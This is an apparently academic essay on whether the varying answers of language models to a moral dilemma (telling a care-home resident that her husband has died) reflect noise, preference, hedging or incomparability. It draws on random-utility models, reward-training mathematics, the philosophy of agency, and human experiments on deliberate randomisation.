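Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the values, $s$ is the noise scale, and $F$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the values are equal. Thurstone's $F$ comes from the normal distribution. Luce's $F$ is the logistic curve, which gives the softmax rule that the weighted assistant followed.

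A choice probability of 0.7 corresponds to a difference between the options of 0.847 noise units in Luce's model and 0.524 in Thurstone's. The probability determines only the ratio of the difference to the noise, so an assistant that greatly prefers telling but is very erratic could produce the same split as one that slightly prefers telling and is fairly steady.

In these models, if the assistant values telling more than comforting, it should choose telling more than half the time at any noise level. More noise can lower the rate from 95% to 55%, but not to 45%. So if the assistant tells her in 70% of replays with one wording and 40% with another, response error alone can't explain both figures. The wording must have changed the values or introduced a bias.

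If response error explains the split, a majority vote removes much of the error. The majority of 11 independent samples would be "tell" 92% of the time.

A third option, such as asking the resident to talk about her husband, adds further requirements. If the assistant chooses telling over comforting at least half the time, and comforting over asking at least half the time, then telling has at least as much value as comforting, and comforting has at least as much as asking. The assistant should therefore choose telling over asking at least half the time. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity.

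Strong stochastic transitivity is a stricter condition, which requires the assistant to choose telling over asking at least as often as it makes either of the other two choices. This should hold if the noise scale is the same for every pair, because the gap in value between telling and asking is the sum of the other two gaps and so is at least as large as either.

Luce's model gives an exact figure. The logarithm of the odds equals the difference in value divided by the noise scale, and since the differences add, the odds multiply:

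$$\frac{P(A,C)}{P(C,A)} = \frac{P(A,B)}{P(B,A)} \times \frac{P(B,C)}{P(C,B)}$$

If telling beats comforting with probability 0.7, and comforting beats asking with probability 0.7, then the odds of telling over asking must be 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a probability of 0.845. Thurstone's model with equal noise gives 0.853. Distinguishing these two predictions would take thousands of samples, so the choice of curve hardly matters for most purposes.

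Whether the noise is equal matters much more. Suppose comforting has a mean value of 1 and asking a mean value of 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, while telling has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 2. Telling then beats comforting 54% of the time and comforting beats asking 92% of the time, but telling beats asking only 72% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity but satisfy the weak form.

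A tester must also ask about each pair in a separate prompt. If a single prompt offers all three options and the tester compares their token probabilities two at a time, the product rule holds automatically, because it holds for the ratios of any three positive numbers.

### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from the gift of a kayak to a devastating asteroid impact. They showed a model two of these at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented every pair in both orders, and in most experiments they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1. From the answers, they estimated a mean value and a variance for each outcome.

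The fitted values predicted held-out choices better for larger models. Preference cycles fell below 1% for the largest models. The value that larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average value of its outcomes, and in open-ended questions the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

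These results are stronger evidence for a stable ranking than for any particular account of the noise. The researchers scored predictions only on whether they picked the option the model chose more often, so a prediction of 0.55 counted as correct when the true figure was 0.95. Their statistical model also lets each outcome have its own variance, so a good fit doesn't establish strong stochastic transitivity or the product rule.

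The cycle rate reflects both inconsistency and indecision. An assistant that obeys Luce's model exactly, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.845, would still produce a cycle 15% of the time if one answer were drawn for each pair. Coin tosses would produce one 25% of the time. A rate below 1% is still impressive, but some of the decline with size could be due to larger models giving firmer answers.

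Mazeika and colleagues also found that the estimated mean values hardly changed with temperature, with correlations above 0.99 for the two models they checked. This is weaker support than it sounds, because with a one-token answer, temperature can't change which of two options is more likely in a given prompt.

When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. At $10,000 it always took the money, and at $1,000 it always took the car. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always answering "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference. They averaged the results from the two orders, which turned this habit into a 50/50 split and greatly improved the fit.

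A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide the answer only when the values were close, and averaging would cancel it. The example also doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability. Raising $3,000 to $10,000 is too large a change for the small-improvement test, and raising it to $3,100 would have been more informative.

### Do the fitted values mean anything elsewhere?

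The most disputed results are "exchange rates" between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of saving $N$ people:

$$U(N) = a\ln N + b$$

"Utility Engineering" reports that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such ratios are very sensitive to the slope $a$ because utility is fitted to the logarithm of the number of people saved. If two countries' curves both have a slope of 0.5 and their intercepts differ by 1.15, ten lives in one country equal one in the other. If both slopes are halved, the same gap gives a ratio of about 100. A large ratio can therefore reflect the low weight the model gives to the number of people saved, as well as a preference for one nationality.

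*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tests whether the forced choice created the preference. The researchers asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries using either a four-point scale or a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. Its answers on the four-point scale produced a hierarchy of countries, but on the five-point scale it chose "No preference" for every pair.

This undermines the claim that GPT-4o would sacrifice one nationality for another, but it doesn't prove that the model values them equally. Training may have taught it to say "No preference" whenever someone asks it to rank nationalities, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that a model may deny such preferences if asked directly. A test in which the model allocates help without being asked to compare the groups would settle the matter.

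Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, ran a similar test with lower stakes. They first repeated the forced-choice method on seven models, and the fitted values predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. They then gave the same models writing and translation tasks framed as competitions. If the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who couldn't see the outcomes preferred the work done for the highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

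Direct appeals for effort produced the preferred entry 76.8% of the time, so the models could do better work when pushed. But an agent can have values and still not write a better essay whenever a sponsor offers to promote them. A conscientious translator, for example, does the same job for every client. The experiment shows that a coherent pattern of choices needn't motivate extra effort, but it leaves open whether the pattern guides decisions about the outcomes themselves.

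How researchers infer the values may also matter. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their choices among actions with uncertain outcomes. These estimates described the models' actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did.

### What next-token training rewards

Random-utility models describe a pattern of choices but don't explain where the values or the noise came from. For a language model, how it was trained is part of the explanation.

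In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Suppose that 70% of the texts that reach a certain point continue with "tell" and the other 30% with "comfort". If the model gives "tell" a probability of $p$, its average loss is

$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest when $p$ is 0.7. The loss there is 0.611, and it rises to 1.389 if the model gives "tell" a probability of 0.99. A model that learned this perfectly would give each continuation its share of the texts. If every writer contributed equally, that would also be the share of writers who continue that way.

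A model can match this share without any opinion about the resident. The share depends on the earlier text, so the right forecast may differ between a passage that reads like a nursing manual and one that reads like a family's messages, even if the resident and her question are the same.

Very different populations of writers can also produce the same share. 70% of writers might be certain she should hear the truth and 30% certain she shouldn't, or every writer might be torn and recommend telling her seven times out of ten. A model trained on either population learns to output 0.7.

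### What reward training adds

Standard training from human feedback, which comes next, usually gets its rewards from the Bradley-Terry model, which has the same form as Luce's. The probability that a rater prefers one reply to another is therefore the logistic function of the first reply's reward minus the second's. If 70% of raters prefer telling to comforting, the reward for telling is 0.847 higher.

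Halpern and colleagues give the objective as the expected reward minus the penalty for departing from the starting point, called the reference model. With only two answers, if the reference model tells with probability $q$ and the new policy tells with probability $p$, the training maximises

$$p\,r_T + (1-p)\,r_C - \beta\left[p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}\right]$$

where $r_T$ and $r_C$ are the rewards for telling and comforting, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

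$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \frac{r_T - r_C}{\beta}$$

So the new log-odds are the reference model's log-odds plus the reward difference divided by $\beta$. With any number of replies, the best policy gives each one a probability proportional to its reference probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$.

The table shows the result when 70% of raters prefer telling.

| Reference probability of "tell" | Trained probability, β = 1 | Trained probability, β = 0.1 |
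|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.9995 |
| 0.5 | 0.700 | 0.9998 |
| 0.7 | 0.845 | 0.9999 |

If the reference model is evenly split, a strong penalty reproduces the raters' 70/30 split, while a weak one makes the assistant tell the resident almost every time. The raters and the facts of the case are the same under both penalties, and only the engineer's choice of $\beta$ differs.

Inferring the raters' split from the trained probability is no safer. If only 52% of raters prefer telling, the reward difference is 0.080, and an even reference with $\beta$ at 0.1 gives a trained probability of 0.69. A trained probability of about 0.7 could therefore come from a clear majority of raters and a strong penalty, or from a nearly even split and a weak penalty. With an even reference, the policy matches the raters' proportions only when $\beta$ is 1. If the reference probability is 0.7 and 70% of raters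 prefer telling, the policy overshoots to 0.845 even with $\beta$ at 1, in effect counting the same opinion twice if the reference model had already learned it from text.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the raters' votes with the majority choice before training the reward model. A 51% majority and a 99% majority then get the same label, and no later choice of $\beta$ can recover the difference.

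Arbitrary choices about which replies to compare can also affect the probabilities. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicate replies can change the rewards and the total probability that the model gives to an answer. Among the 100 carers whose preferences formed a cycle, asking the resident about her husband had the highest score, with 125 wins to 105 for telling. If the developer includes four wordings of asking instead of one, and the carers split evenly between them, telling has 285 wins and each wording of asking has 275. Telling now comes first, although none of the carers has changed their mind.

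### Losing the minority answer

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the policy puts all its probability on the reply with the highest reward. Liu and colleagues report that Xiao and colleagues found "preference collapse", in which the model gives the highest-reward reply more often than expected even when the reward model captures people's preferences. The overshoot from 0.7 to 0.845 is a small example of how that can happen.

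The collapse matters most where people disagree about values. On a factual question, such as the capital of France, the model doesn't need to preserve a minority view. But a model that tells every bereaved resident the truth no longer reflects the 30% of raters who favoured comfort, and readers could easily mistake its near-certainty for moral confidence. Nash learning from human feedback wouldn't help here, because with only two answers it also favours the majority's choice every time.

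For a one-token answer, the effect of a weak penalty looks just like that of a low temperature. A user could in principle recover the 70/30 split from a model trained at $\beta$ = 0.1 by sampling at temperature 10. But they would have to know $\beta$ and the reference model's split, and an ordinary reply sampled at that temperature would be mostly gibberish.

### Many characters in one model

People who write about the same dilemma have different values, and a model that predicts their text has to be able to continue in any of their voices. On one view of language models, each sample therefore comes from a simulated character, and the overall probability is a weighted average:

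$$P(\text{tell}) = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of character $k$ and $p_k$ is the probability that this character tells her. The 70/30 split could come from a blunt character with a weight of 0.7 who always tells and a gentle one with a weight of 0.3 who never does. It would then be a mistake to ask how strongly the model prefers telling, since each character has a definite view and the model has no view of its own.

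Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that one network can produce several coherent sets of values. They told Llama 3.3 70B that it was a particular American politician and fitted values to its choices. The values for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.13 for Sanders and Donald Trump. This shows that a prompt can select a character, but not that an ordinary prompt draws one at random. Training a model to be a consistent assistant may leave a single character with nearly all the probability.

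A mixture of characters can break rules that noise around one set of values would follow, even if every character is perfectly consistent. If the 100 carers are characters, each equally likely to answer, the model would violate weak stochastic transitivity by choosing telling over asking with probability 0.60, asking over comforting with probability 0.85, and comforting over telling with probability 0.55.

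However, a mixture of consistent characters can't explain every cycle of preferences if each comparison draws on the characters in the same proportions. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the mixture's three probabilities can't add up to more than 2. The carers' figures add up to exactly 2. An assistant that preferred each option to the next with probability 0.7 around the whole cycle would reach 2.1, which no such mixture could produce.

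A tester could also ask two related questions in the same conversation, such as whether to tell the resident about her husband and about her sister, who has also died. If the blunt or gentle character stays for both answers, the assistant will tell her both things 70% of the time and neither 30% of the time. Independent draws would give both 49% of the time, neither 9%, and one of each 42%. But the answers may also match because the first is in the model's context when it produces the second, so a cleaner test would give two copies of the network the same character without giving either the other's answer. A prompt that describes the character would do this, but it would also remove the randomness that the test was meant to explain.

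### Is sampling a kind of choosing?

All of these accounts might seem to attribute too much to the model. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, an International Conference on Machine Learning paper, Keshet (2026) argues that drawing from a probability distribution doesn't make a model the author of its output. On his view, only an agent that can commit itself to an action can be morally responsible. Such an agent must have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, which he calls intrinsic intentionality, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. He argues that language models meet neither condition and so are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

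Keshet compares a model's words to a thermometer reading of 22°C. The reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a thermometer that gives the wrong reading has malfunctioned rather than made a mistake. Randomness doesn't make an action the agent's own just by making it unpredictable. He thinks the same of models that write out several lines of reasoning and select one, which he believes select by likelihood, consistency or an external score and never recognise anything as a reason.

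Keshet answers four objections. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may treat a system as having beliefs if doing so predicts its behaviour well. Keshet replies that a useful prediction doesn't give the system commitments. Functionalists think that mental states depend on causal roles, whatever the system is made of. He replies that similar inputs and outputs don't establish that the states mean anything to the model. Compatibilists think free action requires only the right kind of responsiveness to reasons, which he says models also lack. The fourth objection is that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments. He replies that a model may defend keeping promises in one context and breaking them in another without treating either view as binding.

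The point about randomness seems right, since raising the temperature doesn't give the assistant more freedom. But it settles less than the title suggests, because the random draw comes after the network has computed its probabilities. If anything in the model responds to reasons, it does so in that computation, and would still do so if the software always picked the most likely token.

Keshet's account of the computation is more open to dispute. He says that models learn to predict text from examples and that sampling plays no part in training. That is true of next-token training, but in reward training the model samples its own replies and is adjusted to make the high-scoring ones more likely. The result may still fall short of commitment, but "statistical patterns in language" no longer fully describes what shaped the probabilities. A statistical mechanism could also respond reliably to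 a nurse's report. Keshet would say that the mechanism doesn't recognise the report as a reason, so his reply to the compatibilist depends on his claim about intrinsic intentionality.

Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, defends a position in between. He distinguishes sensitivity to norms (the ability to track and adapt to them) from responsibility for following them. He thinks models have the sensitivity but can't own their commitments or answer for them, and that confusing the two could let developers and institutions escape accountability. Leighton is discussing the norms of language, but if the distinction carries over to moral norms, a model's probability could be evidence about moral considerations even if nobody can blame the model for its answer.

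### Variation that follows the facts

A thermometer has no commitments, but its readings aren't noise, because they rise and fall with the temperature. Similarly, whether the variation in a model's outputs is noise depends on what that variation tracks.

Suppose an auditor collects conversations with many residents and finds that the assistant told 70% of them the truth. In 60% of the cases, the notes suggested that the resident would remember the news, and the assistant told 90% of those residents. It told only 40% of the others. Some of the variation that looks random in the overall figure therefore follows a fact that matters morally. The total variance is 0.21, and the expected difference in memory accounts for 0.06 of it, or 29%. The rest might be noise, or it might follow something the auditor hasn't recorded, such as how distressed each resident was.

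Replays of one conversation are harder to interpret because the resident's memory and distress are the same in every replay. Differences between the answers can't come from differences between the cases, but they can still come from the assistant's reasoning. In the toy assistant with four possible openings, the 30% of replays that ended in comfort were those in which it had opened by focusing on her distress. That opening was chosen at random, but the answer that followed was a sensible response to a real consideration.

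A tester can check whether distress matters to the assistant by changing the case. If the resident asks for her husband calmly, an assistant that comforts people because they are distressed should comfort her less often, while changing the room number should make no difference. If both changes shift the frequency equally, the distress the assistant mentions probably doesn't explain its choices. If only the first change shifts it, the 30% contains some moral information, which an auditor will discard by taking a majority vote to remove the noise.

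## What experiments on people who choose repeatedly show

People also answer the same question differently on different occasions, even when nothing relevant has changed. Economists explain this in three main ways. People's preferences may shift from moment to moment, which resembles a model that answers as a different character each time. They may have stable preferences but make mistakes, which is response error. Or they may vary their answers on purpose, which comes close to a mixed strategy. Experimenters have more ways to separate these causes than someone who only counts a model's answers, because they can pay people, warn them that a question will return and ask them afterwards why they switched.

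### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had 80 students choose one lottery from each of several pairs. Each lottery had four equally likely prizes, paid in tokens worth 5 cents each. In one "hard" pair, the first lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens and the second paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. The first paid more on average (50 tokens against 44.5) but was much riskier. In the easier pairs, one lottery was plainly better.

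The students first saw each pair several times, scattered among other questions, without being told that pairs would repeat. Later they saw seven of the pairs three times in a row, and this time they knew about the repeats in advance. The computer paid them for only one round, chosen at random from all of these, so they couldn't collect a balanced set of lotteries by varying their answers.

If shifting moods or lapses of attention cause the switching, it should mostly stop when the same question is repeated immediately. But 71% of students switched at least once when the repeats were consecutive, compared with 90% when they were far apart. Nearly all the switching was on hard pairs. In the consecutive rounds, the median response time on hard pairs was 7 seconds for the first choice and 2 seconds, about as long as it takes to move the mouse, for the next two. Two coders classified the explanations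 of 52 students who switched in these rounds in the same way. Of these students, 41 said they had switched deliberately, mostly to hedge or diversify, and only one claimed to be indifferent.

This is good evidence that many people randomise on purpose, though their reason for doing so may be mistaken. One student varied the answers in the hope of winning more tokens, but this doesn't raise the average prize. The test also assumes that preferences don't change between consecutive questions that a person knows are identical, though Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that preferences could change that fast.

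The 71% is a share of people, so we can't compare it directly with the care-home assistant's 70%. On the hard pair above, 45% of students gave mixed answers across the three consecutive rounds. That would happen if every student chose their favourite about 82% of the time, independently in each round, or if 60% of students tossed a fair coin each round and the rest always gave the same answer. Three answers per person are too few to estimate an individual's probabilities with any precision, whereas a tester can sample a model thousands of times.

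### Why anyone would want a mixture

An agent that maximises expected utility never strictly prefers a mixture to the best option in it. *Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that can have such a preference. The agent has several utility functions. For each one, it finds the sure amount of money that is as good as a given lottery, and it values the lottery at the lowest of these amounts. The lowest amount for a mixture of two lotteries can be higher than the lowest amount for either lottery alone, so the agent can strictly prefer the mixture.

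The same idea applies to moral views. Suppose each policy has an average score under each of two views, honesty and kindness, and the assistant judges the policy by the lower score.

| | Honesty score | Kindness score |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her | 6 | 3 |
| Comfort her | 1 | 8 |
| Ask about her husband | 4 | 4 |

Always telling is worth 3, always comforting is worth 1 and always asking is worth 4. Telling with probability 0.7 and comforting with probability 0.3 scores 4.5 under both views, which is better than any fixed choice. So the 70/30 split could be what the assistant prefers on reflection, even though neither 0.7 nor 0.3 is its credence in anything.

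If comforting is no longer an option, mixing telling with asking lowers the kindness score below 4, so the assistant always asks. Removing comforting therefore cuts its rate of telling from 70% to zero. This violates regularity, the condition that removing an option can't make another option less likely. Random-utility models always satisfy regularity, and so does any fixed mixture of consistent characters. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that the deliberate randomisers in their model must violate it unless their choices involve no randomness.

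A tester can use this to distinguish hedging from response error without asking the agent anything. If removing an option never lowers how often any other option is chosen, this kind of hedging is an unlikely explanation. A drop is weaker evidence for hedging, because people often violate regularity and hedging need not be the cause. A model's answers might also shift simply because the list of options is shorter.

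### Paying for a coin

In one of the scattered rounds for each pair, Agranov and Ortoleva's students could also pay one token to have the computer toss a coin between the lotteries. Twenty-nine percent did so at least once. They paid mainly on hard pairs, where 24% of students used the coin, compared with 8% on easy pairs and 4% on pairs where one lottery was better by construction.

Someone who is indifferent between two lotteries has no reason to pay for a coin flip to choose between them, since taking either one is just as good and costs less. Neither does someone whose preferences keep changing, provided they maximise expected utility at the moment of choice. Paying the fee is therefore evidence that someone wants the mixture, or at least wants to avoid deciding. Declining to pay is less informative, because a student who wants a mixture can alternate between the lotteries for free.

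The label on a randomising option seems to affect how often people choose it. Agranov and Ortoleva (2022), in *Revealed Preferences for Randomization*, report that 53% of subjects in one experiment used a free coin flip. In another, the randomising option was labelled "I am not sure what to choose", and subjects took it less than 10% of the time.

### Indifference or indecision

Indifferent and indecisive people are both drawn to a free coin flip that decides for them, so Cettolin and Riedl (2015) offered one over a range of choices in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*. Subjects could bet on either of two urns, each containing 100 red and black balls, and win €15 if the draw matched their chosen colour. The second urn had an unknown mix. The chance of winning from the first urn fell from 100% to 0% in steps of 5 percentage points over 21 questions. Each time, subjects could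 pick an urn or say they were indifferent and have a fair random device pick for them.

Someone who can rank the urns completely should value the unknown urn at some definite chance of winning, say 42%, and want to use the random device in one question at most. Yet 48% of subjects used it at least twice, usually in consecutive questions. Consecutive questions differ by a small improvement to the known urn, and continuing to randomize despite such an improvement indicates incomparability. Cettolin and Riedl suggest that these people hold a range of beliefs about the unknown urn. Someone who thinks its chance of winning is between 33% and 47%, for example, can't rank it against a known urn that offers 35%, 40% or 45%.

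To check whether the subjects just didn't care about 5 percentage points, Cettolin and Riedl replaced the unknown urn with a sure €7.50 for a new group. Only 10% of that group used the device more than once. For a third group, they restored the unknown urn and raised its prize to €20. About 60% of this group used the device repeatedly, and they tended to use it where the known urn offered a higher chance of winning, as the range-of-beliefs account predicts.

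These results support incomparability, with some reservations. The main figure covers only 35 of the original 55 subjects, because Cettolin and Riedl (2019) excluded anyone who made an obviously inferior choice in the first or last question. They report similar results with everyone included. Someone with a complete ranking could also choose the coin toss repeatedly because they like mixtures. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* therefore describes the pattern as inconsistent with complete preferences that also satisfy certainty independence. In this experiment, that condition puts the value of the coin toss halfway between those of the two urns, so the toss can't be better than both.

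A later experiment makes the sure-money comparison less convincing. Agranov and Ortoleva (2023, *Ranges of Randomization*) used a similar list of questions but let people randomise between the options without calling it indifference. Most people randomised in most questions. According to Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, when people chose between a sure sum and an even chance of $20 or nothing, they wanted on average to randomise for every sum from about $5 to about $12. Cettolin and Riedl found almost no repeated randomising in this kind of choice. The two designs differ in several ways, but many people may want a mixture without being willing to say they are indifferent.

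A range that wide makes the results of the small-improvement test harder to interpret. If people still want to mix after one option has improved by several dollars, a continuing split could indicate either incomparability or a strict preference for mixing. Charging a fee to mix would help separate the two, though an indecisive person might also pay to avoid deciding.

The odds people choose may also partly reflect how sure they are. Agranov and Ortoleva mention work by Sara Arts, Qiyan Ong and Jianying Qiu, who found that people's chosen probabilities of randomising were systematically related to their stated confidence in the decision. This gives the credence reading some support. But confidence that one is choosing well between lotteries is different from confidence that an act is right, and a chosen probability can be related to stated confidence without being equal to it.

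### When there is a right answer

None of these experiments can show that a choice was mistaken, because only the subject knows which lottery suits them. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, avoided this problem by asking 113 subjects to choose the longer of two lines. Subjects saw the lines one at a time and earned more for choosing correctly. One line was always 240 pixels long and the other was 1 to 30 pixels shorter. Subjects knew that the lines always differed in length. They judged each of 12 pairs five times with only the two lines as options, and five times with a third option that let the computer toss a coin.

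Subjects forced to choose were right 49.7% of the time when the difference was 1 pixel, 74% at 7 pixels and almost 99% at 30 pixels. The 7-pixel result is close to the care-home split, but in the pixel experiment we know that one answer was correct and the minority answers were errors. The response error hypothesis predicts this.

With a 1-pixel difference, subjects did no better than chance when forced to choose, yet they took the coin in only 19% of the trials that offered it. Only one person took it all five times. Across all the pairs, there were 518 cases in which a subject took the coin at least once for a given pair, and the subject took it every time in only 3 of them. So reports of indifference also vary from trial to trial. If a tester adds "either" to the care-home assistant's options and gets it in 20 samples out of 100, this doesn't establish that the assistant is indifferent,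 or that it is indifferent 20% of the time.

Duffy and Smith acknowledge that some subjects may have randomised on their own instead of using the coin, although this would have been difficult because the repeats weren't obvious. Others may have preferred the coin's known odds to their own unknown accuracy. Subjects who avoided risk in a separate task used the coin more, which supports that explanation.

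### Watching the hand

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, repeated the lottery experiment with 49 students and recorded their mouse movements. The cursor started each trial at the bottom centre of the screen, and the lotteries were in the upper corners. When someone is torn between the two, the cursor's path tends to curve towards one before ending at the other. Adamo and Coricelli measured the area between the actual path and a straight line to the chosen lottery, and treated a larger area as a sign of conflict.

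The switching rates were similar to those in the original experiment, at 84% when repeats were far apart and 65% when they were consecutive. When repeats were consecutive, the first path was the most curved and the next two were much straighter, as if the students had planned all three answers at the start. The curvature stayed the same when repeats were far apart.

Twelve students switched even on questions designed so that one lottery was better. When the repeats were far apart, their paths were more curved on the trials where they switched. They rarely switched when the repeats were consecutive. Adamo and Coricelli attribute this group's switching to error. The other 37 students switched about equally often with distant and consecutive repeats. With distant repeats, their paths were no more curved when they switched than when they didn't, so Adamo and Coricelli conclude that these students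 were randomising deliberately.

The case for error in the small group is fairly convincing, but the case for deliberation in the larger group is weaker, because a person whose preferences had changed since the last repeat could also move straight to the new favourite. In the consecutive rounds, the larger group's paths curved more when they switched. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as planning, although they treat the same pattern as a sign of error in the small group. They also suggest that students offset earlier choices with later ones, but three choices per question are too few to show this. They fitted two simple models to the choices, and the one with random error did better than the one with deliberate coin-tossing. They call that comparison inconclusive because both models were so simplified.

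### Choices that affect other people

Choosing between lotteries for oneself is very different from the care home case. But Agranov and Ortoleva also gave 57 students a choice between $13 for each of three people, themselves included, and an unequal split of $17 for themselves, $27 for a second person and $1 for a third. The students knew they would face this choice three times in a row, and 42% of them varied their answers. The equal split has a smaller total, so this looks more like a moral dilemma than most of the lottery questions do.

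Moral conflict may make people more willing to randomise. In an experiment by Alvaro Sandroni, Sandra Ludwig and Philipp Kircher, described in Agranov and Ortoleva's overview, subjects could take €7.50 and leave another person nothing, take €5 each, or toss a coin to decide. About a third chose the coin, compared with only 6% when the options were money and a mug, both for the subject. Subjects may have used the coin as a compromise between selfishness and fairness, or to avoid responsibility for the result. Unlike the draw for the minibus seat, the coin toss favours one person, because the subject always gets at least €5 while the other person gets either €5 or nothing.

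These subjects made choices and didn't give moral verdicts. A student who chose the equal split twice and then the unequal one may have thought all along that equal shares were fairer. The outcomes were also gains, and early results mentioned in the same overview suggest that people who like randomising over gains dislike it over losses. It is therefore risky to generalise from these experiments to a decision about how to avoid hurting a bereaved woman.

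### Which designs carry over to models

All these subjects could remember their earlier choices. In the consecutive rounds, a student who had just picked the risky lottery could choose the safe one next to balance it, and could later explain why. Independent samples from a language model share no such memory, so the assistant that comforts the resident in replay 71 can't be balancing what it did in the 70 earlier replays.

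A hundred separate samples therefore resemble Agranov and Ortoleva's scattered questions, with even less chance of recognising a repeat. Duffy and Smith needed nearly identical lines to get something similar from people. With models, a tester gets it without any special design, but cannot compare scattered rounds with consecutive ones, which was the main evidence that people randomise on purpose.

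The tester can partly restore that comparison by asking three times within one conversation, after announcing that only one answer, chosen at random, will count. If the assistant's split comes from sampling noise and it sticks to its first answer, it should say "tell" three times in about 70% of conversations and "comfort" three times in the rest. If it draws each answer independently, 63% of conversations should contain mixed answers. Mixed answers alone wouldn't prove deliberation, since models that can see their earlier choices may balance them, as Gemma 4 did in Foster's test. The tester should therefore include easy questions, on which people hardly ever switched. A model that alternates as much on those as on hard questions is probably following a habit. Even a clear result would only show what the assistant does when it can see its earlier answers, and wouldn't explain the split across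 separate samples.

The paid coin carries over well to models if using it has a drawback that matters in the case. For example, the assistant could be allowed to let a random draw decide, but doing so would leave the resident waiting another ten minutes. A model's refusal of the coin may be more informative than a person's. A student can alternate between options without help, but most models can't produce a requested mixture without a randomising tool, so a model that wanted one would have a reason to accept the coin. As with Duffy and Smith's subjects, the tester should check whether the model takes the coin consistently, and should vary the wording of the option.

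The effect of small improvements is easier to test on models than on people. Cettolin and Riedl's subjects saw all 21 questions in one table, so one answer could influence the next. With a model, a tester can put each question in a separate conversation, vary how long the resident's daughter can stay after the news, and measure how often the model chooses to tell at each step. The tester can just as easily remove an option to test regularity.

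Models have no direct equivalent of response times and mouse paths. The length of a model's written reasoning varies, but it may reflect how developers trained the model to write rather than how close the choice was. Asking for an explanation afterwards is also less useful with a model. The students remembered the switches they were explaining, even if some of their explanations were inaccurate. A model that is asked in a new conversation why it sometimes comforts the resident and sometimes tells her has no memory of those choices, so it can only suggest reasons why a model might do both.

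Retesting a model after a few weeks doesn't help either. A person may have thought about the question in the meantime, or lost a parent, so a different answer can reflect a real change of mind. If the model's weights, prompt and sampling settings are the same, a sample taken next month comes from the same distribution as one taken today.

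## What measurements of language models' moral choices show

Researchers who measure models' moral choices often use words that imply an interpretation of the probabilities, without arguing for it. Scherrer and colleagues present their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, as a study of moral beliefs, but they describe what they estimate as the probability that a model "prefers" an action, and call the spread of that probability the model's uncertainty.

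The survey has 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. In one clear scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or run them over. In one ambiguous scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to die. Scherrer and colleagues define the "action likelihood" of an action as the total probability of all the replies that amount to choosing it. They estimate it by asking each question in six forms, which combine three templates with two orders of the options. They sample ten replies per form for the ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones.

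They then average over the forms and measure the spread of the result by its entropy, which is 0 bits if the model always chooses the same action and 1 bit if it splits evenly. A 70/30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits. This entropy is the sum of two quantities that they report separately:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} H(p_z) + \frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6} D(p_z \,\|\, \bar p)$$

Here $p_z$ is the model's distribution over actions under question form $z$, and $\bar p$ is the average over the six forms. The $H(p_z)$ terms give the average entropy within a form. The $D$ terms measure how far each form's distribution is from the average, and so how inconsistent the model is between forms. Three care-home assistants that each tell the resident 70% of the time on average can differ greatly in these quantities.

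| Rate of telling under the six forms | Entropy within a form | Inconsistency between forms |
|---|---|---|
| 70% under all six | 0.88 | 0 |
| 90% under three, 50% under three | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 100% under four, 10% under two | 0.16 | 0.72 |

Only the assistant that tells at the same rate under every question form behaves as we would expect if that rate expressed a credence. The assistant with an inconsistency of 0.72 nearly always has a definite answer, but the answer depends on the question form. Small inconsistencies mean little, because with ten samples per form, chance alone would give the steady assistant a measured inconsistency of about 0.07.

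In the clear scenarios, most models favoured the commonsense action. Among the exceptions, three small OpenAI models had high overall entropy mainly because their answers changed with the question form. Small models from Google and BigScience, a research collaboration, answered fairly consistently across question forms but were uncertain within each form.

Most models' answers had high entropy in the ambiguous scenarios, so the splits don't come just from a fixed amount of randomness added to every answer. But we would expect more even splits in hard cases whether the model had a credence near 0.5, found the options incomparable or had learned from texts whose writers disagreed, so this result doesn't favour any of these three readings over the others.

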